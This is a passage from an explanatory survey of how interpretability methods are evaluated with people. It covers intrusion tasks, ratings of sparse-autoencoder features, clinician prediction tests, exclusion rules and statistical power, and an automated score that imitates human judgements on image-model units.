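Chang and colleagues devised the word intrusion task, which Doshi-Velez and Kim later counted as forward simulation. The participant sees six words in random order and tries to pick out the intruder. The other five are the most probable words in one topic. The intruder has a low probability in that topic but a high one in another, so it doesn't stand out merely because it is rare. Most people easily pick out "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. With car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, they can only guess, and have a one in six chance of being right.

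A topic's score is the share of participants who find the intruder, the word that doesn't belong to the topic. One topic from *New York Times* articles had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" as its top words. Seven of the eight participants chose "taxis", which belonged to the topic, so at most one found the intruder.

The experimenters trained three kinds of topic model on about 8,400 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each. They removed names from the texts because the names had required too much general knowledge from early participants. Online workers then answered the questions in sets of ten, for 7 to 15 cents a set.

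The correlated topic model usually predicted new documents best, but its topics scored worst with people. Latent Dirichlet allocation, an older and simpler model, scored best with people in most cases. Chang and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the correlated model allows for topics that tend to occur together, so an intruding word may come from a closely related topic and fit in rather well. That would make the questions harder without making the topics less coherent. But the model also did worse on a second task, in which people read the start of a document and chose which of four topics did not belong to it. The intruding topic in that task was chosen at random from those with a low probability in the document, so closely related intruders are unlikely to explain the whole result.

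Researchers later applied word intrusion to word vectors, the lists of numbers that many language systems use to represent words. To test one position, they took the words with the highest numbers in that position and added a word with a low number there. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), three judges saw groups such as "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", where "identity" is the intruder. Agreement among the judges rose from 57% for ordinary vectors to 71% for sparse ones, in which most of the numbers are zero. *SPINE* (2017) ran the task on a larger scale, with online workers and 300 positions from each set of vectors.

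The format of the question affects the score. In *Word Equations* (2020), participants were significantly more accurate with hints ($p = 0.040$). In *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024), 19 master's students could also answer that they were hesitating between two words or that all the words seemed to belong together. These options reduce guessing, which would otherwise give even a meaningless group of five words a score of about 20%.

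### Finding the odd passage

A language model feature activates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The same word may activate it in one sentence but not another, so a list of words leaves out part of what the feature responds to. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used short passages instead of lists of words. They tested SAE features from four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters.

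To build a trial, the researchers sort the passages that activate a feature into ten equal bands by strength of activation, choose a band at random, and draw four passages from it. They add an intruder, which is a passage that activates other features but not this one. Every passage is 32 tokens long. They highlight the activating tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder. The number of tokens highlighted in the intruder is the average for the other four passages, rounded down.

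Suppose a feature responds to postponement. A trial, with the passages shortened, might look like this:

1. The match was **postponed** until Thursday because of heavy rain.
2. Fog **delayed** her flight to Oslo by three hours.
3. The museum bought two paintings **from** a private collector.
4. Ministers have **put off** the vote until after the summer.
5. The launch **slipped** to March when an engine failed a test.

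The four genuine passages average 1.25 highlighted words, so the intruder gets one. Anyone who notices that the other highlighted words all concern delays will choose passage 3. Someone who sees no pattern has a 20% chance of choosing it.

Participants neither see nor write a description of the feature. Paulo and Belrose argue that people can understand a feature well enough to recognise which examples belong, even if they cannot sum it up in a phrase. Leaving out the description also prevents a badly worded label from lowering a clear feature's score.

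The authors were the participants. They judged 56 features, mostly in 10 to 20 trials each, and mixed the features so that the same one seldom came up several times in a row. They did not see which band the passages came from.

Readers found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Differences this large between features are unlikely to be noise. If every feature had a true score of 65% and was tested in 15 trials, only about 6% of features would score above 80% by luck, and almost none would score below 30%.

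The 65% score is stronger than it looks next to the scores from image experiments, because participants chose among five options instead of two. With chance at 20%, the earlier correction for guessing implies that they knew the answer in about 56% of trials. Knowing the answer that often in a two-alternative forced choice would give a score of 78%, close to what Zimmermann and colleagues found for single units in image models. The text passages also covered all activation strengths, whereas the image scores came from the extremes.

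Weaker activations were harder to interpret, as they were with images, but two differences in design make the text version easier. First, an SAE feature is inactive on most text, but even the lowest band contains only passages that activate it. Second, the four passages come from the same band, so participants never have to apply what they learned from the strongest examples to weaker ones, which Zimmermann and colleagues required in their harder versions. Paulo and Belrose mixed bands in another experiment, but with a language model as the participant.

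Using the authors as participants probably raised the scores. They knew that the highlighting in the intruder was random, which made a highlighted "from" beside four verbs a strong clue. They also had more experience of SAE features than most people. But the correct answer to each trial was fixed in advance, so hoping that a feature was interpretable could not help them find the intruder. On a smaller set of 40 features, two human participants' scores had a correlation of 0.87, although each feature had only three to five trials.

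### Asking people for a rating

A more direct method is to show people a feature and ask how interpretable it is. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with neurons and SAE features from Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. For each neuron or feature, raters saw the tokens that activated it most and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the experimenters switched it off. Example passages appeared below these tokens, with stronger activations in darker blue. The raters wrote a description of the neuron or feature, then rated its interpretability and the complexity of its meaning from 0 to 100.

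The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, recruited from an online chat group, although the paper calls them crowdworkers. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of raters influenced the results, and expect that ratings from a random sample of people would vary more.

Some of the components were chosen at random, and others were the 30 that most influenced the model's output on one of two tasks. In the first task, the model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject after a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the subject is singular but the nearest noun is plural. In the second, a classifier built on the model predicts from a biography whether the person is a professor or a nurse.

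| Components | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most influential for verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Most influential for classifying biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

SAE features received higher ratings than neurons in every row. Influential features received higher ratings than random ones, but influence made little difference for neurons. This is encouraging for research on circuits, because the features researchers most need to understand seem easier to understand than average.

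The task probably explains much of the 81.5 figure. In the classifier's training data, gender perfectly predicted profession, and many of the influential features detect words such as "he" or female names, which makes them very easy to describe. Verb agreement depends on grammar, which raters handled less well. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described a feature by topic, for example as "text about politics", when a grammatical description such as "plural nouns" would have been better. Chang and colleagues had told their participants to attend to the meanings of words and ignore grammar and spelling. That instruction suits features about topics, but many features of a language model concern grammar or spelling.

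Raters could probably also tell neurons from SAE features by their activations. An SAE feature is zero on most tokens, while Marks and colleagues show a neuron that is positive on tokens that start with a capital letter and negative on many others. A rater who expected SAE features to be clearer might have rated them more generously.

### Blind comparisons of SAE types

Expectations matter even more when researchers compare their own new type of SAE with an old one. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) tried to rule out their influence. The usual sparsity penalty grows with the size of the feature activations, so a standard SAE learns to make them too small. A Gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how strongly, and the penalty applies only to the first computation. It typically needs half as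 many active features for a comparable reconstruction, but this gain would not be worthwhile if people could no longer make sense of the features.

For Pythia-2.8B, five expert raters judged 150 features. Each rater judged one feature from a Gated sparse autoencoder (SAE) and one from a standard SAE for every combination of layer and position within the layer. Seven raters judged 192 features from Gemma-7B in much the same way. The features appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which type of SAE each came from. They looked for an explanation of each feature's behaviour, especially on the examples that activated it most strongly, and wrote down any they found. They also marked each feature as interpretable, maybe interpretable or uninterpretable.

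The researchers scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0 and compared pairs of features, one of each type, that matched in model, layer, position and rater. Because each pair had the same rater, a lenient rater would raise the scores of both types equally. Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A test of whether they were more interpretable gave $p = 0.060$, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that Gated features are "at least comparable", which the interval supports because its lower end is zero.

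Five raters later compared Gated SAEs with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest feature activations, and a JumpReLU SAE sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned in training. Each rater judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, which differed in type, layer, position and sparsity, giving 405 ratings. This time, raters saw passages from the full range of activations and decided whether the feature had mostly a single meaning. The three types received similar ratings.

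With 135 ratings per type, however, the study could have missed a sizeable difference. If raters approve about half of the features of each type, the gap between two types has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. These studies make it unlikely that any of the newer SAEs is much harder to interpret than the alternatives, but they can't rank the SAEs by interpretability. The largest model they cover has nine billion parameters, which is fairly small.

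### Comparing ratings with intruder trials

A high rating shows that a rater found a pattern and believed in it, but nobody checks whether the pattern is right. People's confidence may not match their accuracy, as happened in Colin and colleagues' confidence ratings. Ratings also have no chance level. The average of 32.6 for random neurons could mean that a third of them are perfectly clear, or that all of them make a little sense. Ratings are therefore more useful for blind comparisons than for measuring how much people understand.

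An intruder trial has a correct answer and a known chance level, but a participant can find a random intruder with only a rough idea of the feature. In the postponement trial, someone who thinks the feature responds to bad news would also choose passage 3. The experimenter would need a passage such as "The match was cancelled because of heavy rain", which contains bad news but no postponement, to expose the mistake.

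Such passages are called hard negatives. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence for a description of a feature partly by whether researchers used them. The evidence is weak if the description only fits selected examples that activate the feature. It is moderate if the description predicts activation on unseen passages, and stronger if it also predicts correctly on hard negatives and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. By this standard, the descriptions that raters wrote have weak support, because the raters looked at examples and made no predictions. Intruder trials require people to separate activating passages from one that does not activate the feature, but they don't test a description.

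Ratings can draw on more evidence than intruder trials, whose passages show only what activates a feature. Marks and colleagues showed raters how a component affected the model's output, which can differ from what activates it. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical feature that activates on words about cats and makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. They used an AI agent to describe both what activated real features and what those features promoted. When both descriptions were reliable, they had different meanings for 70.7% of features. A reader could find every intruder for such a feature and still not know how it affects the model's output.

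For 40 features, Liu and colleagues also asked two researchers with experience of SAEs to rate the agent's accounts of how the two sides were connected. The researchers worked independently and did not see the automated scores. Their ratings agreed well with those scores (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78). But they were judging whether an account fitted the evidence they were shown, which is easier than using the account to predict something new.

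Ratings also take much less work. A rater gives one judgment per feature, while Paulo and Belrose needed 10 to 20 trials to get a usable score. But only one person judged each feature in the Gated study, so we can't tell from the ratings how much different people would have agreed.

### Features that need expert readers

Most people can recognise a passage about delays, but features of medical and biological models may respond to things that only a specialist would notice. A lay reader's failure to recognise those things would therefore reveal little about the features.

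Several studies of such models have used sources of expertise other than human readers. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared features of a protein model with Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins annotated by biologists. The best SAEs had features matching 233 of 476 biological concepts. This method uses biologists' knowledge without requiring their time, but it can't identify what a feature represents if nobody has annotated that pattern. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) used language models to describe all 16,384 features of a protein model's SAE. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adapted the intruder task into an automated score, using four genuine stretches of protein and one intruder. *MedSAE* (2025), which used a language model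 to name the features of a medical image model, acknowledges that medical experts still need to check the results.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) tested features with clinicians in *Explanations that Transfer*. They trained SAEs on the representations that a search system uses to match medical questions with passages from the literature. A language model then described each feature from the texts that activated it most. Five clinicians did a forward simulation task with these descriptions as the explanations. They read a description and a new passage, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes") whether the passage would activate the feature.

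The test used 30 features and 30 passages, 15 of which activated the feature in question. The clinicians' averaged answers were right for 27 passages. In the other three cases, the passage activated the feature but the clinicians thought it would not, so the descriptions of those features may have been too narrow. The averaged answers had an AUROC of 0.92, which is the probability that a random activating passage receives a higher rating than a random non-activating one. Guessing would give 0.5.

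Specialist knowledge may matter here. One of the paper's example passages activates a feature for kidney stones but uses the medical term "urolithiasis", and a lay reader who didn't know the word might predict that the feature would stay inactive. But the experiment had no lay readers for comparison, so it can't show how much the clinicians' training helped them.

The 90% accuracy is also an optimistic estimate for a typical feature. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features from the 60 with the best automated interpretability scores, while the dictionaries held 3,072 or 9,216 features. Averaging five people's answers cancels out some individual mistakes, so a single clinician would probably do worse. With only 30 passages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. The clinicians work with the company that employs the researchers, but as in Paulo and Belrose's trials, the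 correct answers did not depend on anyone's opinion. The result is good evidence that experts can use descriptions of the clearest features to predict activations on new text. Testing a random sample from the whole dictionary would show how many other features experts could predict.

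## Participants, controls and statistics

The clinicians' 90% accuracy depended partly on which features they saw and on averaging five people's answers. Every experiment with people involves such choices, and a single one can change a score by more than the differences the experimenters hope to detect.

### Screening out careless answers

Borowski and colleagues ran their matching experiments in a laboratory. The first author explained the task to each participant in person, and participants worked in a darkened room with their chins on a rest. To detect inattention, the experiments included catch trials with an obvious answer, in which one of the query images was a copy of a reference image. Participants missed 2 of 180 catch trials in Experiment I and 13 of 736 in Experiment II, so the researchers excluded nobody.

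Nobody supervises online participants, and Zimmermann and colleagues paid everyone who finished either of their online studies, even those who answered carelessly. Researchers therefore rely on exclusion rules.

| Rule | Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | Colin and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice trials | All correct within five attempts | All correct within three attempts | Four of six correct |
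| Catch trials | Two of three correct | Four of five correct | Four of four correct |
| Time on instructions | At least 20 s | At least 15 s | None reported |
| Total time | 90 to 900 s | 135 to 2,500 s | Within three standard deviations of the average |
| Same position chosen | Not in every trial | In at most 90% of trials | Does not apply |

Someone who clicks at random has a 50% chance of getting at least two of three catch trials right and a 19% chance of getting at least four of five. They would also have to pass the practice trials by luck. If they learned nothing from the practice feedback, about 14% would pass both checks in the 2021 study and about 2% in the 2023 study. Even the looser 2021 rules are good enough, because if a third of the recruits had clicked at random and everyone else had passed, random clickers would make up about 6% of the final sample and lower a score of 67%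 by about one point.

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues admitted only workers with at least 2,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of 99%. They still rejected 57,310 of 133,310 responses, because failing one check removed all of a person's answers. Of the rejected responses, 10,570 were excluded only because the person had already taken part. The other rejections made up about 35% of all responses. Colin and colleagues, who recruited on a different platform, lost only about 14% of their participants, keeping 377 of about 440.

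Excluding this many people can change a result considerably. If the people who failed the 2023 checks had all been guessing, including them would have lowered a score of 80% to about 69%, a drop due more to the workers than to the units. But practice and catch trials are easy versions of the main task, so some people may have failed them because they found the task hard. The 80% would then describe people who are good at matching pictures. The same concern applies to Lage and colleagues' experiment with decision rules, which excluded more than half of its recruits. Exclusion affects comparisons between models less than the scores themselves, as long as every model's participants pass the same checks.

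In the 2021 occlusion study, Zimmermann and colleagues did not require the group that saw no references to get every practice trial right, as the other groups had to, because the trials had no obvious answer without references. More careless people may therefore have remained in this group, which would exaggerate the seven points that references seemed to add. But the two experts scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness probably did not lower any group's score by much.

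### Which components a score describes

Hand-picking units made little difference in Borowski and colleagues' study, but other ways of choosing components can change scores a lot. Marks and colleagues' raters found the SAE features that most influenced a classifier much clearer than randomly chosen features from the same model.

Researchers who sample units at random also have to decide whether to weight layers or units equally. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues drew a layer first and then a unit within it, so their averages give each layer the same weight. Suppose a network has an early layer of 64 units that people predict with 90% accuracy and a late layer of 512 units that they predict with 70% accuracy. The average is 80% if layers count equally and 72% if units do. Counting units equally would probably raise the CLIP ResNet's score, because its later layers were easier to interpret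 and usually have more units.

The experimenters also sampled units from different kinds of layer depending on the model, using only the last layer of each block in GoogLeNet and only the feedforward layers in the vision transformers. Differences between model designs may therefore be partly due to the choice of layers.

Colin and colleagues tried to make models more comparable by choosing, for each model, the three features that mattered most for each of the same 559 photographs. This gives 1,677 trials per model and ensures that the tested features have some effect in the model. But some features were important for many photographs, so the trials covered only 545 different features in CLIP, compared with 1,305 in ViT-B. Each CLIP feature appeared in about three trials on average, and the features that appeared most often counted most towards the model's score.

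The scores describe the features that matter for classifying ImageNet photographs, about 7% of the dictionary for CLIP. A random sample would describe the whole dictionary better but would include many features with little effect on the model's output. The researchers also left out features active on more than 10% of image patches. There were at most about 90 of these per model, but they are probably hard to point to, so leaving them out may have made some models look slightly clearer.

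### Learning during the experiment

In Experiment I by Borowski and colleagues, each person worked in every condition. Differences in skill between people therefore didn't affect the comparison, and ten participants were enough. But what people learn in one condition can help them in the next, so the experimenters varied which kind of reference came first. They also used separate units for practice and showed new query images when a unit returned in another condition. To check consistency, they repeated six trials from each condition at the end, but many participants remembered them.

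In the online studies of 2021 and 2023, each person saw only one kind of reference, so nothing could carry over between conditions. This design also lets researchers add a condition later without repeating the old ones, but the groups may differ in skill, and more participants are needed to average out those differences. In the 2023 study, no participant saw the same unit twice.

The effect of feedback is harder to judge. Participants in the matching experiments learned after every trial whether they had been right, while those in the occlusion experiment received feedback only during practice. Most of Borowski and colleagues' participants said they had changed strategies during the experiment, and lay participants said the feedback had helped them find new ones. If every unit appears only once, feedback can teach people tricks that work for most units, such as choosing by elimination, but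 not what a particular unit detects. Comparing accuracy in early and late trials would show how much of a score comes from practice.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how much explanations improved each person's predictions of a model's outputs. They studied explanations of a model's final decisions rather than of its components, but their controls would work for both. In their forward simulation test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They next studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted outputs for the same new inputs again. Participants never saw explanations for the test inputs, because many explanations reveal the model's output for the input they explain.

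Hase and Bansal also chose test items so that the model was right on half and wrong on half. Someone who ignored the model and always gave the true answer would therefore score 50%. Without this control, a person can predict an accurate model's answers very well just by knowing the subject.

They attribute any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations. This claim is too strong, because participants had also studied the examples a second time and had more practice with the test items. A control group that went through both rounds without explanations would have measured the effect of the extra study and practice.

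### More features or more trials

An experimenter who can afford a fixed number of responses can spread them over many features or ask about a few features repeatedly. Suppose the experiment tests $F$ features with $n$ trials each. People's true accuracy $p$ varies from feature to feature, with an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\tau$. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the model's average score is

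$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{F} + \frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\tau^2}{Fn}}$$

The first term arises because another random sample of features would have contained easier or harder ones. The second term comes from chance in individual trials, and its numerator is the average of $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer.

The table shows four ways to allocate 2,520 responses, with errors in percentage points. The errors are based on an average accuracy of 80% and a standard deviation of 15 points, the figure from a pilot by Zimmermann and colleagues.

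| Features | Trials on each | Error from choice of features | Error from trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 90 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 84 | 30 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 840 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2,520 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The error from trials depends only on the total number of responses, so it is the same in every row. Testing more features reduces the error from sampling features, but running more trials on the same features does not. With 84 features, the standard error would still be 1.6 points even with unlimited trials.

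Colin and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a pilot with 80 neurons of DINOv2, but their calculation makes the advantage look larger than it is. They repeatedly drew smaller samples from the pilot data and measured how much the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied between samples. Its standard deviation was 0.029 with 10 neurons and 0.006 with 60. But any 60 of the same 80 neurons will have nearly the same average as all 80. The published figures imply that individual neurons' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.10. The average of 60 neurons drawn from the whole model would therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.013, about twice the reported 0.006.

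The pilot's alternative was to keep all 80 neurons and collect fewer responses on each. The standard deviation was 0.038 with one response to a single image per neuron, and 0.008 with one response to each of ten images per neuron. The second design takes ten times as many responses. Because the pilot did not compare designs with equal numbers of responses, the formula supports the researchers' decision better than their simulation does.

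A study with one trial per feature can describe a model but provides almost no information about any particular feature. Zimmermann and colleagues also wanted to know why some units are easier to understand than others, so they needed a reliable score for each unit. Even with 30 trials, a unit that people predict correctly 80% of the time has a binomial standard error of about 7 percentage points. This standard error does not account for differences between participants. If the same few people judge every feature, testing more features will not average out their unusual skill or carelessness.

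### Power, comparisons and cost

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. For the 2023 study, the first authors and other lab members did the matching task on two models and found a gap of ten points between them, which was 0.67 standard deviations, given a standard deviation of 15 points. A standard program calculated that 86 units per model would give a 95% chance of detecting such a gap at a significance threshold of 0.01. Thirty responses per unit would keep the standard error of each unit's score below ten points. At 40 trials per person, 86 units would have needed 64.5 people, so Zimmermann and colleagues settled on 84 units and 63 people per model.

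The researchers chose the threshold of 0.01 to allow for up to five tests, because each additional test adds a chance of a false positive. But nine models form 36 pairs, and the final analysis used Holm's correction, which for 36 tests compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, the next with 0.05/35, and so on. This protects against false positives but makes real differences harder to detect than planned. Finding no significant difference between two models is therefore weaker evidence that they are equal than the 95% suggests.

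Zimmermann and colleagues expected noisier answers when they replicated the laboratory experiment online in 2021, so they recruited 130 people per condition, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. Participants scored 19 points higher with photographs than with feature visualizations, about twice the original gap.

Hase and Bansal had much less data per condition. They collected 2,166 responses from only 32 students, who took 39 tests covering ten combinations of explanation method and dataset. Answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, as do answers about the same item, so the researchers calculated their uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both people and items. This gives wider intervals that reflect the uncertainty more accurately than treating every response as independent.

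Their clearest result was for LIME, a method that approximates a model around one input with a simple weighted sum. LIME raised participants' accuracy by 11 points, plus or minus 9, when the model predicted people's incomes from facts about them ($p = 0.014$). The only other significant improvement had $p = 0.032$. They ran 20 tests of this kind, so one significant result could easily arise by chance, and neither improvement would remain significant after correcting for 20 tests. The study gives good reason to doubt that explanations generally help much, but it can't establish which explanations work.

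Money limits all of these choices. The 2023 study cost about $12,000, mostly in payments to workers, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's units would cost about $25,000. That estimate may be low, because they spent about 16 cents for each response that passed their checks, and at that rate the 200,000 responses needed would cost more than $30,000. Colin and colleagues paid $2.95 per participant, or about $1,300 before platform fees, and could cover nearly 6,000 features in six models because they collected only a few answers about most features.

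### Feeling sure and being right

People's ratings of their own understanding are easy to collect but can disagree with other measures of interpretability. Participants in Colin and colleagues' study rated their confidence from 1 to 5 when they described a feature. DINOv2's features received the highest average confidence, 3.68, but the model ranked last in localizability and agreement and second to last in plausibility.

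The averages for the six models ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68, and the people who rated their confidence were not the ones who clicked on the photographs. The result shows that someone choosing a model by its confidence ratings would have chosen the wrong one, but six models are too few to show that confidence and understanding are unrelated.

Participants' confidence can be more informative within a model. In the 2023 matching task, this was true for photographs but rarely for feature visualizations. In the 2021 replication, online participants seemed more confident with feature visualizations than the laboratory participants had been, although they scored much lower.

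Participants also disagree about how intuitive an explanation is. Borowski and colleagues asked people to rate, from −100 to 100, how intuitive they found feature visualizations as explanations of photographs. The ratings varied widely and averaged near neutral, even though people chose correctly in 82% of trials using the same kind of picture.

Hase and Bansal tested whether ratings of explanations predict their usefulness. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed why the model had "thought what it did", and then predicted the model's output for an altered version of the input. The researchers found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. The 95% interval for the change in prediction accuracy when a rating rose from 4 to 5 was −2.9 to 5.2 percentage points for movie reviews and −2.6 to 5.3 for the income data.

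As Hase and Bansal say, this doesn't prove that ratings are unrelated to how much an explanation helps. A gain of five points per rating step would add up to a large difference between the lowest and highest ratings. LIME helped most with the income data and also received the highest average rating there. But an explanation that combined several methods was among the highest rated on both datasets and didn't clearly help anyone.

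Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared ratings with performance in two related tasks (*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, 2020). Participants saw photographs of meals and explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage. The explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision, as in forward simulation. In the other, 65 people received the AI's recommendation with an explanation and judged the meals themselves.

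People who predicted the AI's decisions were right 64% of the time whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients, and 62% of them preferred the similar meals. Among people who judged the meals with the AI's help, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, which the group also trusted more. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, this group answered correctly only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with similar meals.

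Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people avoid mental effort when they can. To predict the AI, people have to study the explanation, but when judging a meal they can simply accept the recommendation. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the tasks also differed in other ways, including pay ($2 against $5) and whether participants saw the true fat content, and repeating the experiments can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the task. When 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar meals, which supports the idea that preferences depend on how closely people attend to the explanation.

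An experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, which Buçinca and colleagues cite, also gives reason to doubt ratings. People trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid the bias. Results are mixed on whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. According to *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), heatmaps did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about pictures, while Treviso and Martins found some explanations of text models useful. Neither study tested whether ratings predict usefulness, so the case against ratings rests on a few studies with different tasks. It is still strong enough that a rating should not replace a test with right and wrong answers.

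### What to look for in a study

Before relying on a claim that people understand a component, a reader should be able to find at least the following:

- a task with a correct answer, and a baseline score from people who did the same trials without a useful explanation
- the number of people recruited and the number kept, with exclusion rules that the researchers set in advance and applied equally to every group
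- how the researchers chose the components, and from how many
- an error margin that accounts for differences between components and between people, rather than treating every response as independent
- the number of comparisons the researchers made and, if they report no difference, the smallest difference they could have detected

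## Machines that take the same test as people

Testing people on every unit of even a small network would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a program that answered as people do would avoid that cost. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) wrote such a program for the image-matching task and named its result the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS).

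### Choosing an image by similarity

The program receives the same pictures as a participant: nine strongly activating references, nine weakly activating ones and two query images. It uses DreamSim, a measure of how alike two pictures look, to compare them. DreamSim embeds each picture with several vision models that were fine-tuned on people's judgements of which pictures resemble each other, then takes the cosine similarity of the embeddings.

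Call the strong references $E^+$, the weak references $E^-$, and the strongly and weakly activating query images $q^+$ and $q^-$. The program averages the similarity between a query image $q$ and the nine pictures in a set $E$ to get $s(q,E)$. It then calculates how much more each query image resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-)$$

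If $\Delta_+$ is larger than $\Delta_-$, the program has matched the pictures correctly. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns the gap between them into a probability of answering correctly, and the MIS is the average of that probability over 20 trials with different pictures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big), \qquad \text{MIS} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i$$

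For the dog-head unit, suppose the query images are a poodle and a bridge, with these average similarities:

| Query image | To the nine dogs | To the nine buildings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Bridge | 0.18 | 0.45 | −0.27 |

The gap is 0.35 − (−0.27) = 0.62. The resulting probability depends on the constant $\alpha$, which the workshop paper and the final version, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, both print as a multiplier of 0.16. With that formula, the program would have only a 52% chance of getting this easy trial right. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 4, and no unit could score above $\sigma(0.64)$, or about 65%. Yet the paper reports averages of 0.99 for the easiest units. Dividing by 0.16 instead gives $\sigma(3.9)$, or 98%, for the poodle and the bridge, so the researchers probably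 used the constant as a divisor.

They chose its value using the human scores for a random 5% of units, so that the program's scores would cover roughly the same range as people's. They fitted nothing else to the human answers. The MIS averages probabilities instead of counting correct answers, so a program that chose correctly every time by a gap of 0.05 would score 58%.

### Checking the score against people

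The human answers released in 2023 provide a score for each of 767 units, and the MIS had a correlation of 0.80 with these scores. Each human score averages only about 30 answers, so it partly reflects chance. The researchers simulated new answers for every unit and estimated a noise ceiling of 0.82, the highest correlation any measure could reach with such noisy scores. The program is therefore about as good as these data can show, and proving that another program is better might require more human answers.

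The result depends on DreamSim. With two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, the correlation was only 0.50 and 0.70.

When the researchers averaged the scores by model, the correlation rose to 0.98. The comparison has 14 points from nine models because two of the models appear in several versions of the test. The extra points apparently come from versions with less extreme query images, on which people did much worse. People scored near 80% on the ordinary version for all nine models, so much of the 0.98 correlation may come from the program also doing worse on the harder versions. LPIPS and DISTS did almost as well as DreamSim in this comparison, even though they were much worse at predicting scores for single units.

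A better check is to predict human scores before anyone collects them. The researchers computed the MIS for all the units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that people had not yet judged, and picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network. The highest had an average MIS of 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They then recruited 236 new participants for the usual matching task. People did significantly better on the high-MIS units than on randomly chosen units, and significantly worse on the low-MIS units. Average human scores were also close to the predicted values.

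Among these new units, the correlation between the two scores was 0.85. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 0.80, because leaving out the middle of a range raises a correlation. The match between predicted and actual averages is more convincing, because people's scores on both groups would have moved back towards the average if the extreme scores had been mostly luck.

### What the score found in 835 models

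The program scores all the units of a typical model in less than an hour on one graphics processor. The researchers used it to score more than 70 million units from 835 image models, and they estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. The best units scored about equally well in every model, so the averages differed mainly because of the worst units. Some models had a separate group of units that scored only slightly above 0.5, which suggests that people could hardly predict them.

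More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Scores also fell as accuracy rose during the training of a ResNet-50. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training pictures, then fell for most of the remaining 99 passes. The researchers suggest that a network first learns simple detectors, such as ones for colours, and later replaces them with complex ones that are harder to recognise.

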